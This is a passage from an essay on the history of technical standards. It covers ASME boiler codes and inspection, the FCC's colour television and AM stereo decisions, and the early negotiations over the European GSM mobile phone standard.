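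States set different rules for old boilers already in use. Cook reproduces a 1921 comparison for lap-seam boilers more than 20 years old. Wisconsin required a safety factor of 4.5, California 5.5 and Massachusetts 6, which would have limited the Grover design to 89, 73 and 67 psi. If the boiler was second-hand, Massachusetts required a factor of 8, or about 50 psi. Owners could keep old boilers at lower pressures as they aged, rather than having to scrap them all on one date.

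### From a private code to state law

Like the boiler makers' association in 1889, ASME could not make anyone follow its code. States could, and they did so through adoption by reference, in which a law or regulation gives a private document legal force without restating its contents. California's 1917 order made the 1914 edition part of the state's safety rules, changing it only for boilers already installed. The state had sent its draft through committees in San Francisco and Los Angeles on which makers, users, insurers and unions all had seats, according to the California Industrial Accident Commission.

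The main objection in California came from western boiler makers, who feared that a national code would let eastern firms take over their market. According to Cook, the state's largest maker instead built more boilers in the three years after the state adopted the code than in the previous ten, and 30% more cheaply. This evidence is limited because it concerns one firm, and the three years fell partly in the First World War, when demand for boilers was probably high.

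By 1921, seven of the eight states in the comparison and the city of Detroit applied the ASME code to new boilers. Massachusetts, which had acted first, still used its own rules. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Heating Boilers and Other Heat Storage Sources* now adopts the 2019 edition of the relevant ASME section. According to ASME, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province have adopted parts of the code.

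A law that adopts one edition of the boiler code, as California's did, can become outdated, but a law that also adopts later changes lets a private committee alter legal duties without a legislative vote. A Maine bill, *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957), took a middle course by requiring a state board to follow the code and its amendments as nearly as practicable, which left officials some discretion.

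ASME also gave the states a say in the code. In June 1915 it set a procedure for answering questions about the code's meaning, and in October 1916 it formed a conference committee of representatives from the states and cities that had adopted the code or were about to. The committee also began to issue "code cases", which permit a new material or method before the main text covers it. It added sections on heating boilers in 1923, on other pressure vessels in 1925 and on nuclear vessels in 1963. The 2001 edition ran to more than 16,000 pages, and over 800 volunteers work on the code at any one time.

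### Inspectors that every state would accept

A shared code did not end the state stamps, because a state might accept the code and still doubt another state's inspector. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded it on 2 December 1919, though ASME's chronology dates the founding to February. They wanted a single inspector qualification that all the states would recognise. Myers called the new body the enforcement arm of the ASME committee.

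Engineered Systems' *Data Reports Preserving the Boiler Industry's Past and Registering the Future* describes how the National Board registered boilers. An inspector with a Board commission examined each boiler during construction, then signed the maker's report and added a commission number. The maker filed the report with the Board and stamped the boiler. Participating states accepted the stamped boiler with no further requirements, and the filed report made a counterfeit stamp easier to catch. Registration cost between 25 cents and $3, depending on the boiler's size. By 1924 the Board had 338 commissioned inspectors, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

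Insurers did most of the checking. In California an insurance company's inspection replaced the state's if the inspector held a state certificate. The company had to report its findings within 21 days and tell the state if it cancelled a policy. Massachusetts has a similar arrangement today. Under the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR*, an authorised inspector is an insurance company employee who holds both a state certificate and a National Board commission. The inspector does not work for the maker, and the insurer loses money if a bad boiler passes. Anyone designing outside testing of AI models would want a similar incentive.

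### Did boilers become safer?

National counts of explosions do not show whether the rules made boilers safer. The Hartford company counted 365 explosions in 1897. Cook gives 300 to 400 violent explosions a year for the early 1900s, with 400 to 500 deaths, about twice the figures for 1880. But the number of boilers had also grown, so the risk per boiler may already have been falling before Massachusetts acted. ASME calls the record of boilers built to its code outstanding but does not give a rate.

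The Hartford company's inspection records are more useful. Cook reports 3,832,669 internal inspections between 1866 and 1920, of which 393,900 took place in 1920. The rates below separate 1920 from the earlier years.

| | Before 1920 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous defects per 100 inspections | 16.9 | 5.9 |
| Boilers condemned or refused insurance per 1,000 inspections | 8.4 | 2.9 |

Both rates fell by about two-thirds. The first column is an average over more than fifty years, so it doesn't show when the improvement came. The company also saw only boilers whose owners wanted insurance. The ASME code can explain only a small part of the change, because the code was only five years old in 1920 and most boilers then in use predated it.

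Better materials and insurance inspection probably account for more of it. Steel plates replaced wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and makers were already offering seams in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted strap, which avoids the bending that cracked the Grover boiler. Fressoz's *Political economy of safety standards* compares nineteenth-century France, where the state set boiler standards, with Britain, which left safety to industry. The French officials who supervised the standards had far fewer resources than the specialised British insurers, and Fressoz judges that the insurers controlled the risk effectively.

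## Colour television in the United States, 1940–1953

In 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, adopted a colour television standard that most set makers opposed. The FCC had no power over the sets in people's homes comparable to Massachusetts's power to stop a factory from running an unapproved boiler. In 1953 it replaced the 1950 standard with one that industry engineers had written.

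### The black-and-white standard of 1941

A television set must draw its picture in the same pattern the station's camera scans. *The Following Program*, a National Archives account of the dispute (Dishman, 2013), reports that the FCC compared the two to a lock and a key. In 1940 manufacturers disagreed about the pattern, and the FCC withheld full commercial operation until they settled on one. Their engineers formed the National Television System Committee (NTSC), which submitted a standard on 8 March 1941. The FCC approved it on 30 April, and commercial service began on 1 July (Reitan, *CBS Color Television System Chronology*).

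The FCC could withhold permission to broadcast television commercially, which all the rival firms wanted, until they agreed on a standard. There was also little equipment to scrap, since Americans had bought only about 8,000 sets before the war, according to the trade newsletter Television Digest (1950). RCA, the largest firm in the industry, later told a court that television owed its growth to this single standard. Justice Black quoted the passage in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radio Corp. of America v. United States* (1951).

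Under the 1941 standard, an electron beam draws 525 lines across the screen, first the odd lines and then the even ones. Each half-picture is called a field. The beam draws 60 fields a second, which makes 30 full pictures, or 15,750 lines. The signal must fit into a 6-megahertz radio channel, which limits how much detail a station can send.

### Two ways to add colour

Colour television needs three pictures, in red, green and blue, where black and white needs one. The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), a network that did not make television sets, sent the three pictures one after another. In the system that its engineer Peter Goldmark first demonstrated in 1940, a disc of coloured filters spun in front of the camera, so that it recorded one colour at a time. A matching disc spun in front of the screen at home, and the viewer's eye blended the colours.

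Because each colour appeared in only one field out of three, the picture would have flickered at the old rate. CBS therefore raised the rate to 144 fields a second and, to save room in the channel, cut the number of lines from 525 to 405. The beam had to draw 405 × 72 = 29,160 lines a second, 1.85 times as many as before. Each line could therefore carry less detail, and horizontal resolution fell by the same factor, from 380 to 205.

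Existing sets could follow a signal of roughly 15,000 to 16,000 lines a second. CBS's colour signal fell outside that range, so a set could not show the programmes, even in black and white, unless its owner bought an adapter to change its scanning rates. To see them in colour, the owner also needed a converter, which added the spinning disc. The disc had to be at least twice as wide as the picture tube, which in practice limited screens to 12½ inches while buyers were moving to 16 inches and more.

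RCA, which made sets and owned the NBC network, kept the 1941 scanning pattern and used no moving parts. Three camera tubes viewed the scene through mirrors, one tube for each colour. The equipment sampled the three signals in turn, about 11 million times a second, so that each line became a row of green, red and blue dots. Later fields filled the gaps between dots of the same colour. Old sets could show the picture in black and white without modification, so engineers called the system "compatible". But a timing error of one eleven-millionth of a second produced the wrong colour.

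### Why the FCC chose CBS

The FCC heard 53 witnesses between September 1949 and May 1950. RCA's trained operators could not keep the colours aligned through a single demonstration, and skin tones came out wrong. Its direct-view home receiver contained three picture tubes and a set of mirrors, and the FCC thought it too bulky, complicated and expensive to sell in quantity. A third company, Color Television Inc., offered a compatible system whose lines visibly crawled. CBS showed good colour, indoors and out, on sets that were easy to operate. All seven commissioners agreed that CBS had the best system.

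The FCC's chairman, Wayne Coy, explained the reasons to an audience of engineers that September, in *Color Television Standardization* (Coy, 1950). He said the FCC wanted colour sets that ordinary families, not just the rich, could afford and operate. The commission was also about to open the last suitable band of radio spectrum to commercial television, and feared that colour would have no chance later unless it provided for colour now. Some owners would have to pay for adapters, but Coy thought it unfair to deny colour to 40 million families for the sake of 7 or 8 million sets.

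He was also suspicious of delay, saying that it was "entirely too easy to invent a new compatible system" whenever the FCC was ready to adopt an incompatible one, and that each new hearing would give the public time to buy millions more sets of the old type. The FCC also discounted the set makers' support for RCA, because in 1946–47 many of the same firms had recommended an earlier system that failed its field tests.

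The FCC was right that the number of sets in use was growing fast. The table below applies to each set the price CBS's witnesses gave for an external adapter, $32 to $50 before installation. Two set makers, Philco and DuMont, put the total cost at $75 to $125, which the FCC dismissed as unreasonably high. The set count in the last row comes from RCA's (1953) petition for a new standard.

| Date | Black-and-white sets | Cost of adapting all of them |
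|---|---|---|
| End of 1946 | about 15,000 | under $1 million |
| August 1950 | 7 million | $224–350 million |
| June 1951 | 10.5 million | $336–525 million |
| 1953 | over 24 million | $768 million–1.2 billion |

These sums paid only for a black-and-white picture with less detail than before. The FCC accepted estimates that adapting and converting a 10-inch set to colour would cost $110 to $150.

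### An ultimatum to the set makers

On 1 September 1950 the FCC offered to postpone its decision and look again at compatible systems if manufacturers promised by 29 September to build their new sets to "bracket standards". These sets would handle anything from 15,000 to 32,000 lines and 50 to 150 fields a second. They would show CBS colour programmes in black and white, so the number of incompatible sets would stop growing. If too few manufacturers agreed, the FCC would adopt the CBS system at once.

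Television Digest calculated that manufacturers would have to switch production by about 10 November. Manufacturers told the newsletter that the change would take between 60 days and six months, and most put the extra cost at $50 to $75 a set. Their trade association would not coordinate a reply because it feared an antitrust case. The FCC received 36 responses, 30 of them from manufacturers, and none promised to meet the date.

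On 10 October the FCC adopted the CBS system by five votes to two. Commissioner George Sterling, who dissented, complained that nobody had raised bracket standards during the hearings and that the idea had surprised the manufacturers.

The set makers were earning a great deal without a colour standard, whereas Farrell and Simcoe's model of a deadline assumes that nobody earns anything until there is a standard. The makers were on course to sell about six million black-and-white sets in 1950 and could go on selling them whatever the FCC decided about colour, so they could tolerate the outcome it had threatened. Some dealers reported cancelled orders after the October decision, but Television Digest found no great upset in the market.

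Its announcement did not work as a focal point either, because each maker had good reason to expect the others to ignore it. Admiral's president wired his distributors a message to pass on to 16,000 dealers, saying that CBS colour would "fumble along for a few months". But by December Time listed Westinghouse, Bendix and Sears, Roebuck among the firms planning to make CBS equipment, so a large colour audience might have won over more makers.

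Stations had little reason to build that audience. The FCC allowed them to broadcast in CBS colour but did not require it. A station that did so lost every viewer without an adapter, along with the advertising revenue those viewers brought in. Commissioner Frieda Hennock, the other dissenter, had warned in September that this would make the transition long and difficult.

### The lawsuit and four months of colour

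RCA sued in Chicago on 17 October. The court suspended the new standard in November, then ruled for the FCC by two to one in December, but kept the suspension in place for an appeal. The dissenting judge, Walter LaBuy, saw "ample basis" for thinking scientists would soon solve the compatibility problem. Dishman attributes this passage to the whole court, but the trade magazine Broadcasting (1950) identified it as LaBuy's dissent.

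The Supreme Court upheld the FCC on 28 May 1951. Justice Black wrote that courts should not overturn an agency's decision merely because they doubt its wisdom. Justice Frankfurter doubted the wisdom of the FCC's decision. He thought firms would have less reason to improve on a standard once the FCC had fixed it, and he predicted that those who expected compatible colour to fail would be proved wrong "in the very near future."

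CBS began commercial colour broadcasts on 25 June, on five stations. Few manufacturers would make colour sets, so CBS bought the owner of a set maker, Air King. Production of CBS's only colour model, priced at $499.95, began on 20 September. Reitan reports that the factory made 400 sets and shipped 300. Allen DuMont, a competitor, said that CBS shipped 200 and sold 100. By mid-October, CBS was broadcasting 12 hours of colour a week, all outside the main evening hours. According to the Early Television Foundation, CBS found no sponsors as the schedule grew, though its president, Frank Stanton, testified that some programmes had them.

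On 19 October 1951 a senior defence-production official, Charles E. Wilson, asked CBS to stop making colour sets to save materials for the Korean War. CBS agreed at once and broadcast its last colour programme, a football game, the next day. On 20 November the government formally banned the manufacture of colour sets for the public, though factories could still make black-and-white ones.

### The compatible standard of 1953

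Industry engineers had meanwhile revived the NTSC to work on compatible colour. *Color Wars!*, by Deksnis, describes how they started from RCA's system and added improvements from Hazeltine, Philco, General Electric and others. Their signal carried the picture's brightness in the form that old sets already used, and the colour information on a separate wave within the same channel.

The committee petitioned the FCC in July 1953, and the FCC adopted the committee's standard on 17 December. According to the order in Broadcasting Telecasting (1953), the FCC deleted the CBS rules and gave compatibility as one of its reasons. Viewers could decide whether a colour set was worth the price, because they would still receive the programmes in black and white without one. CBS supported the change, although it said the new signal still failed two of the FCC's 1950 criteria. It argued that circumstances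 had changed enough to justify applying them less strictly.

### Why the 1950 choice failed

The Korean War explains when CBS stopped, but probably not why it failed. CBS had sold at most a few hundred sets before Wilson's request, and it told Congress in March 1953 that it had no plans to resume. The government lifted the ban the next day. DuMont called Wilson's request "a move to take Columbia off the hook." He was not neutral, but CBS's quick agreement fits his account. The war did give manufacturers a good reason to refuse bracket standards in 1950, because they expected parts shortages.

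Reitan blames RCA's lawsuit, which delayed commercial colour while the public bought more incompatible sets. The delay made matters worse, but by the manufacturers' count there were already about 8 million sets when the FCC adopted the CBS system, and the number grew by roughly 30% before the first commercial colour broadcast. A station that switched to colour at either time would have lost nearly its whole audience.

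The FCC's lack of power over set makers mattered more. It had also lacked that power in 1941, but manufacturers followed the black-and-white standard because they had written it and needed it to sell sets. In 1950 the FCC could still have used its power over stations by making colour broadcasts a condition of their licences, though Television Digest reported that commissioners seemed divided over this. Such a rule would have taken programmes away from millions of households that had just bought a set, and no commission was likely to enforce it for long. The sets already in homes had therefore weakened the only power the FCC had. The CBS system would have met far less resistance in 1946, but the version CBS proposed then needed a 16-megahertz channel, and the FCC rejected it in 1947 partly because it used too much spectrum.

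The FCC also chose while RCA's system was improving quickly. Even Goldmark, CBS's engineer, said that it had improved "a thousand percent" in a few months, according to a manufacturer's objections summarised in Television Digest. Waiting was risky only if compatible colour failed, because if it succeeded, the growing number of black-and-white sets could all show the new broadcasts. The decision therefore depended on how likely RCA was to succeed. The FCC saw "no reasonable prospect" that RCA could correct its system's colour faults, but engineers corrected them within three years.

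The FCC was more hopeful about CBS. Without a projector, the CBS system could exceed a 12½-inch screen only by using a single picture tube that showed all three colours. RCA had demonstrated such a tube, and the FCC listed the tube's defects as a reason to reject RCA's system. It nevertheless counted on manufacturers to perfect one for CBS. In September it had admitted that adopting the CBS system immediately would mean relying on "speculation and hope" about the tube, but in October it adopted the system anyway. Three decades later, the FCC declined to choose among rival AM stereo radio systems.

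Colour sets sold slowly even under the right standard. The Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Color Television* reports that only 10% of American homes had one in 1965. Sets were expensive and hard to adjust, as the FCC had feared in 1950, and manufacturers were slow to promote them while black-and-white sets still sold well. Because the standard was compatible with black-and-white sets, stations could broadcast in colour during those years without losing the viewers they would have lost under the CBS system.

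## AM stereo radio in the United States, 1977–1993

In 1982 the FCC declined to choose among five incompatible systems for broadcasting AM radio in stereo, and left the choice to stations and radio manufacturers. When Congress ordered the FCC to pick one in 1992, Motorola's system had already beaten the others, but about seven in eight AM stations still did not broadcast in stereo.

### Why AM stations wanted stereo

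AM radio carries sound by varying the strength of a radio wave. FM varies the wave's frequency and uses a wider channel, so it has less static and reproduces music better. From 1961 FM stations could also broadcast in stereo, with separate sound for the left and right loudspeakers. *FCC Policy and AM Stereo* (Huff, 1988) reports that 70% of radio listeners tuned in to AM in 1973, and that 70% tuned in to FM by 1985.

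Several firms proposed AM stereo in the late 1950s. The FCC turned them down in 1961, calling the benefits "clearly de minimis", or too small to matter. It wanted to help FM, which was then the weaker service. *AM Stereo and the FCC* (Braun, 1994) attributes FM's later success partly to stereo, but also to a 1962 FCC plan for assigning FM licences and a 1964 order that barred FM stations in larger markets from repeating an AM station's programmes for more than half their airtime. Adding stereo to AM was therefore unlikely to reverse FM's rise.

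### Five systems that did not work together

The five systems came from Harris, Magnavox, Motorola, Belar and a partnership between Hazeltine and Kahn Communications, the small firm of the engineer Leonard Kahn. Ordinary radios could play all of them in mono, so the sets people already owned were not the obstacle they had been for CBS colour.

Each system added the stereo information differently, so a stereo set built for one could not decode the others. Magnavox shifted the timing of the wave. Kahn put the left channel just below the station's centre frequency and the right channel just above it, so a listener could get crude stereo by tuning one old radio slightly low and another slightly high.

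Stations and radio makers each had reason to wait for the other. A station that bought Harris equipment would gain nothing if its listeners' radios decoded only Motorola's signal, and radio makers risked choosing a system that stations didn't use. Converting a station cost $10,000 to $20,000, while the receiver industry faced costs in the tens of millions.

Most stations and set makers cared more about having one system than about which one it was, but the inventors cared a great deal about which one won. Magnavox expected set makers to pay it as much as $4 million a year in patent royalties if its system won, and the losers would collect none. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, the inventors had a large vested interest.

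### Testing and scoring

The FCC had not run its own tests for FM stereo either. An industry committee narrowed 17 proposed systems to seven and organised field tests in 1960, and in April 1961 the FCC adopted a composite of the Zenith and General Electric systems.

Four industry bodies tried to repeat this for AM, setting up a test committee in 1975. The committee tested the Magnavox, Motorola and Belar systems and found all three nearly comparable to FM stereo. Harris's prototype was not ready. Kahn refused to take part, saying his firm could not afford it and the committee's purpose was to "head us off". He ran his own trial on a Baltimore station.

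The FCC opened its inquiry in June 1977 and in 1978 promised a "full and systematic comparative evaluation" of all five systems. Belar asked the FCC to do the tests in the FCC's own laboratory, but the FCC refused because of the workload. Firms therefore measured the systems themselves, using different methods, and sent in the results.

By early 1980 the FCC's staff disagreed about whether the agency should choose an AM stereo system. Its economists and its Broadcast Bureau wanted to set minimum technical rules and let the market decide. Its engineers wanted one system. Over a few weeks a staff committee scored each system in 11 categories, and Magnavox came first. On 9 April the commissioners voted four to two for Magnavox.

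Every sponsor except Kahn had promised to accept whichever system the FCC picked. Belar, Motorola and Harris began to back away from that promise after they lost. The following week, engineers at a broadcasters' convention in Las Vegas attacked the choice, partly because the Magnavox signal could cause a popping noise in receivers. Some of their stations had already paid about $12,000 each for Kahn's equipment. The FCC refused to publish its scoring table, and Motorola cited court rulings against agencies that relied on undisclosed studies.

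When the staff tried to write a legal defence of the decision, they found gaps in the evidence. They left 19 of the 55 marks blank in their revised table, which ranked Motorola first. On 31 July 1980 the FCC reopened the question and asked for more data. A third table, in 1982, ranked Magnavox first again. The totals below are out of 100, but those for July 1980 count the blank marks as zero.

| System | Spring 1980 | July 1980 | March 1982 |
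|---|---|---|---|
| Magnavox | 73 | 51 | 76 |
| Motorola | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Harris | 63 | 50 | 72 |
| Belar | 71 | 41 | 58 |
| Kahn-Hazeltine | 59 | 51 | 65 |

In the law journal note *Don't Make Waves*, Schreiber (1983) argued that the FCC should revise its criteria and compare the systems again. Kahn's system, which the FCC had never ranked first, was the clear leader by Schreiber's criteria. The systems were close enough that the ranking depended on who chose the criteria.

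At the April 1980 meeting, two commissioners had suggested that the FCC simply draw lots if the systems were equally good. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, an early random choice is also better when the sponsors have a lot at stake. Most commenters opposed a lottery because they thought the technical evidence was good enough to support a choice. In 1983 the National Black Media Coalition petitioned for a lottery because many minority-owned stations were on AM, but the FCC dismissed the petition.

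A lottery would have spared the FCC from defending its scores in court, but it might not have satisfied the losers. Harris made transmitters and could sell them under any standard, so it would rather have had a rival's system than none, as the model assumes. Kahn's firm probably had much less to gain from a rival's success, which may be why he fought the longest.

### The decision not to choose

By 1982 President Reagan had appointed three commissioners, including a new chairman, Mark Fowler, who wanted less regulation. On 4 March the FCC voted six to one to let stations use any system that met minimum rules on interference and stereo performance. Its main reasons were that the test data were not comparable, the weights were a matter of judgement, and the scores were close. It also argued that a mandate would give one firm a monopoly and discourage improvements. The FCC accepted that perhaps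 no system would win, and said this would show that consumers did not want AM stereo.

The dissenting commissioner, Abbott Washburn, doubted that listeners would buy several incompatible sets when they could already get FM stereo. James Quello voted with the majority but called it "sheer folly" to expect the public to choose a national system in a reasonable time. Braun thinks the majority's commitment to deregulation decided the outcome, while the uproar over Magnavox gave Quello and another supporter of a single standard a reason to go along.

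The FCC called the decision a "bold, new step". It took the same approach to teletext and direct satellite broadcasting, and later a similar one to digital mobile phones. But in 1988 it said it would set a standard for high-definition television.

### General Motors chooses

The FCC had left the choice of an AM stereo system to the industry, but antitrust law stopped trade associations from steering their members towards one system and stopped groups of stations or set makers from choosing one together.

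Delco, the General Motors division that made the radios for about 90% of the company's vehicles, tested the systems and picked Motorola's in December 1982. Nearly 40 radio makers followed. An FCC official had told the commissioners in 1980 that General Motors might settle the matter this way. The FCC had acted in the name of consumers, but they had little say, since most got whatever radio came with the car.

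Belar had already dropped out, and Magnavox gave up in early 1984 with six stations on the air. In August 1983, the FCC ordered Harris's equipment off the market after finding that it differed from the version the FCC had approved. Harris adopted Motorola's system in December 1984, leaving only Motorola and Kahn less than three years after the FCC's decision.

Competition among the remaining systems would have done no harm if radios could decode every system. Sony sold some radios that could, then stopped, and Kahn claimed that Motorola had used its patents to block them. *Performance of Single and Multiple System AM Stereo Decoder Receivers* (Adams, 1987) reported a government laboratory's tests of such radios. The Commerce Department concluded that decoding several systems did not inherently reduce sound quality, but that radio makers had too little interest in building such sets.

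In January 1988 the FCC rejected petitions to make Motorola's system the official standard. That April, Kahn sued General Motors for patent infringement, and Motorola then sued Kahn and Hazeltine to have the patent declared invalid. A judge dismissed Motorola's suit in 1989, but Kahn's was still in court in 1992.

### A mandate after the market had settled

On 27 October 1992 the President signed a law that gave the FCC one year to adopt a single AM stereo standard. According to the FCC's short chronology, *AM Stereo Broadcasting*, 591 stations used Motorola's system when the agency began work on the rule, 37 used Harris's and fewer than 20 used Kahn's. Manufacturers had sold 24 million Motorola-type receivers, and none made a receiver for Kahn's system. The FCC adopted Motorola's system on 25 October 1993, according to the National Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Adopts Single Standard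 for AM Stereo Broadcasting*.

Braun estimates that about 13% of AM stations had adopted stereo by late 1993, which implies roughly 5,000 AM stations in all. About 91% of the stereo stations used Motorola's system, or only about 12% of all AM stations.

Fewer than 60 stations used a system other than Motorola's, so the mandate was easy to impose but could not achieve much. It settled which system a station should buy, but most owners who wanted stereo already knew that, and it did not require any station to broadcast in stereo.

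After adopting the rule, the FCC discovered it had overlooked 20 comments, all opposing Motorola's system. It addressed them in its *Supplemental Order* (1994) but left the decision unchanged, reasoning that stations and set makers had already converged on Motorola's system during twelve years of open competition. Some commenters said Motorola had manipulated the market, but the FCC found no new evidence of this. Kahn had by then asked a federal court to review the rule.

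### Did the refusal to choose kill AM stereo?

Braun quotes Klopfenstein and Sedman's (1990) conclusion that the failure of AM stereo to spread without a clear standard was evidence against leaving standards to the market. The first few years fit their account well. Before the decision, the set makers' trade association had warned that manufacturers and broadcasters would put off investing until one system won, and many did.

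Uncertainty over the standard explains the later years less well. By 1988 about 28% of new cars came with Motorola-type radios, and the industry had sold 16 million receivers. Station owners could convert for $20,000 or less and had little doubt about which system to buy. If stereo could have won back listeners, converting should have been a good investment. Yet in 1989 only about 9% of AM stations broadcast in stereo. In large markets, where a larger audience could repay the cost, 28% did. Kahn's lawsuits may have put off some owners, but they threatened receiver makers more than stations.

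The rival explanation for AM stereo's failure is that music was leaving AM anyway. AM's share of listeners had fallen to about half by 1979, three years before the FCC declined to choose a standard. Many AM stations had turned to news and talk, which gain little from stereo. One Californian wrote to the FCC in 1979 to ask why anyone needed to "hear static and news in stereo". Even Washburn, who had voted for a single standard both times, later said the economic case for AM stereo was not particularly strong. Braun, who had promoted AM stereo for a radio station in the 1980s, thinks it quite possible that a standard would not have made much difference.

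FM stereo shows that a standard alone does not make stations convert to stereo. FM had a single system from the start, and equipment cost $2,000 to $4,000 per station. But only a quarter of FM stations broadcast in stereo by 1965, and fewer than half by 1971. Most had converted by the mid-1970s, when FM was growing and stereo receivers were common. AM stereo arrived while AM was shrinking, so its lower adoption rate is weak evidence about the effect of a standard.

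Canada and Australia are a better comparison because both made Motorola's system their official standard. Around 1990, 80 stations in Canada, 75 in Australia and 580 in the United States used it. Relative to population, Canada had about a quarter more of these stations than the United States, and Australia had nearly twice as many. This suggests that an official standard helped, though the gap may partly reflect how many AM stations each country had and how many listeners had already switched to FM.

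An early choice of system would probably have led more stations to broadcast in stereo, but it is unlikely to have kept music on AM. The FCC lost nearly five years, from 1977 to 1982, trying to choose a system. The market then took less time to narrow the contest to Motorola and Kahn. Quello believed that standing by Magnavox would have meant three years of litigation. He may have been too pessimistic, since RCA's challenge to the 1950 colour standard reached a final ruling in just over seven months.

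## Two European standards: GSM mobile phones and MAC satellite television, 1982–1995

When the FCC opened new spectrum for digital mobile phones in 1994, it let operators choose the standard, much as it had let stations and set makers choose one for AM stereo. European governments wanted a common standard for digital phones and another for satellite television. GSM, the phone standard, had operators in every European country by 1995 and then spread around the world. European law backed MAC, the television standard, from 1986, but broadcasters largely ignored the standard.

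### Phones that stopped at the border

In the early 1980s European countries were building mobile phone networks that were often incompatible with their neighbours'. *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013) describes NMT in the Nordic countries, TACS, adapted from an American system, in Britain, and separate national systems in France, Germany and Italy. Each system had a small market, so phones stayed expensive. At the end of 1993 these analogue networks had 7.4 million users in Western Europe, fewer than one person in forty.

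An international conference opened the 900 MHz radio band to mobile phones in 1979. In June 1982 the Netherlands warned CEPT, the association of Western Europe's postal and telephone administrations, that countries would soon fill the band with additional incompatible systems. With Nordic support, the Dutch persuaded CEPT to set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, which gave GSM its initials and first met in December 1982.

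Most CEPT members were state-owned monopolies. Dupuis, who led the French delegation, writes in *Operators cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that they generally also acted as regulators and protected their national equipment makers. CEPT could not compel its members to follow a standard. Haug, who chaired the GSM group, recalls in *The Road To GSM* (2007) that members rarely reached unanimity and often followed CEPT standards poorly, and that some people inside the telephone administrations doubted the project.

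Protectionism ended up helping the GSM group because it left two of Europe's largest countries with only a small installed base to protect. In 1983 French and German manufacturers proposed a new analogue standard for both countries, to keep out the Nordic and British systems. The two governments dropped this plan in autumn 1984 and committed themselves to GSM. But the manufacturers still opposed using a foreign system in the meantime, so France and Germany reached the late 1980s with a largely untapped mobile market and an empty 900 MHz band.

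### Wide channels or narrow ones

The group favoured a digital system, in which the phone turns the voice into a stream of numbers before transmitting it. The harder question was how many phones should share each radio channel. The phones would take turns, each sending a short burst many times a second. In a narrowband design, each channel is narrow and serves only a few phones. GSM's channels, for example, are 200 kHz wide and carry eight calls. A wideband design has far fewer channels, but each is much wider and faster and serves many more phones.

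*Wideband versus narrowband*, part of the company history of the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson, explains why wide channels were awkward for any country with little spectrum to spare. The band had room for 25 MHz in each direction, and in many countries analogue networks already occupied 10 MHz of that. The wideband designs needed blocks of at least 5 MHz, so only three would fit in what was left, compared with 75 narrow channels. With three blocks, a government would have struggled to move its analogue users across and license new operators. Wideband was also uneconomical in thinly populated areas, which mattered more to the Nordic operators, who expected to cover everyone, than to French officials who saw mobile phones as something for large cities.

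Between December 1986 and January 1987 the French research centre CNET tested prototype radios in Paris, four of which the French and German administrations had commissioned. According to Ericsson, the results were a severe setback for CD900, the wideband system that the French manufacturer Alcatel and its German company SEL had developed in Stuttgart. Ericsson had entered a narrowband system of its own, but Haug also recalls that the French and German specialists preferred narrowband, while their superiors preferred wideband.

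The group met in Madeira from 16 to 20 February 1987 to choose between narrowband and wideband. Thirteen of the 15 delegations backed narrowband, and only France and Germany held out for wideband, according to Ericsson's *ERA's proposal*. Haug remembers engineers from both countries more or less admitting that the narrowband design was better, but saying they would lose their jobs if they went home and reported a Nordic victory.

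Alcatel had the most to lose. Dupuis describes its wideband system as ready-made and, to a significant extent, proprietary, whereas most of the participants had contributed to the narrowband design. A wideband standard would have given Alcatel a head start and some control over what its rivals could build, so in Farrell and Simcoe's terms it had a large vested interest.

### How the four governments settled it

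At one point the meeting seemed likely to adopt both systems, which would have cut France and Germany off from the rest of Europe. Stephen Temple, a British civil servant, proposed adopting "working assumptions" instead. The delegates would continue with narrowband for the time being, without declaring a winner, and could make improvements later. This spared the French and German engineers a defeat and allowed the technical work to continue.

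Germany changed sides within a month. A week after Madeira, opposing teams argued for wideband and narrowband before the head of the German telephone administration at a two-day hearing in Darmstadt. Siemens, the country's other big supplier, backed narrowband. According to Ericsson's *Diplomacy required*, Siemens and Ericsson had secretly agreed that Siemens would sell Ericsson's base stations to the German administration and support Ericsson in the standards group. On 17 March the German minister announced that Germany would adopt narrowband.

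France held out longer. In April Philippe Glotin, who ran Alcatel's mobile division, attended a seminar in Brussels where every speaker favoured narrowband. Ericsson's *All agreed* reports that this made it clear Europe would go ahead with or without Alcatel. Alcatel then faced the same choice as firm 2 in the first payoff table when firm 1 is certain to build standard A. It preferred its own design, but a share of the common market was worth more to it than a standard nobody else used.

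The other countries made this easier by accepting some French changes. Two concerned how the signal carries data and corrects errors. Östen Mäkitalo, a Swedish engineer in the negotiations, called them trivial and said his side accepted them for the sake of appearances. France also secured frequency hopping, in which a phone jumps from channel to channel so that interference on one does not spoil the call. The Madeira meeting had already made hopping compulsory for phones and optional for networks, and France wanted a political guarantee that nobody would reopen this decision. Dupuis, who is defending a French idea, thinks that without hopping GSM would soon have lost out to CDMA, a rival digital method. If he is right, a concession made to save face improved the standard.

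Ministers confirmed the choice at Bonn on 19 May 1987. The signatories were Geoffrey Pattie for Britain, R. Panella for Italy, Marcel Roulet for France and Christian Schwarz-Schilling for Germany. They agreed that Europe should have a single standard and that operators in their four countries must cooperate to offer a commercial service by 1991. At Britain's request, they also called for a memorandum that would bind the operators. Ericsson lists the ministers of all 15 countries or their representatives as signatories, but Dupuis mentions only four countries. The Science Museum's catalogue entry for the surviving British copy, *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987*, supports Dupuis. Ingenia's *A spectrum of generations games*, a magazine profile of Temple, also gives four countries but places the signing in Venice.

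### Frequencies and orders

A month later, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve 9 MHz of spectrum in each direction for a pan-European digital mobile service by 1 January 1991, and to plan for the service to take over the whole band as demand grew. The service had to encode voices digitally, let a subscriber from one country use the networks of the others, and follow a common specification, which CEPT's engineers were still writing. The directive gave no other technical detail and did not order anyone to build a network.

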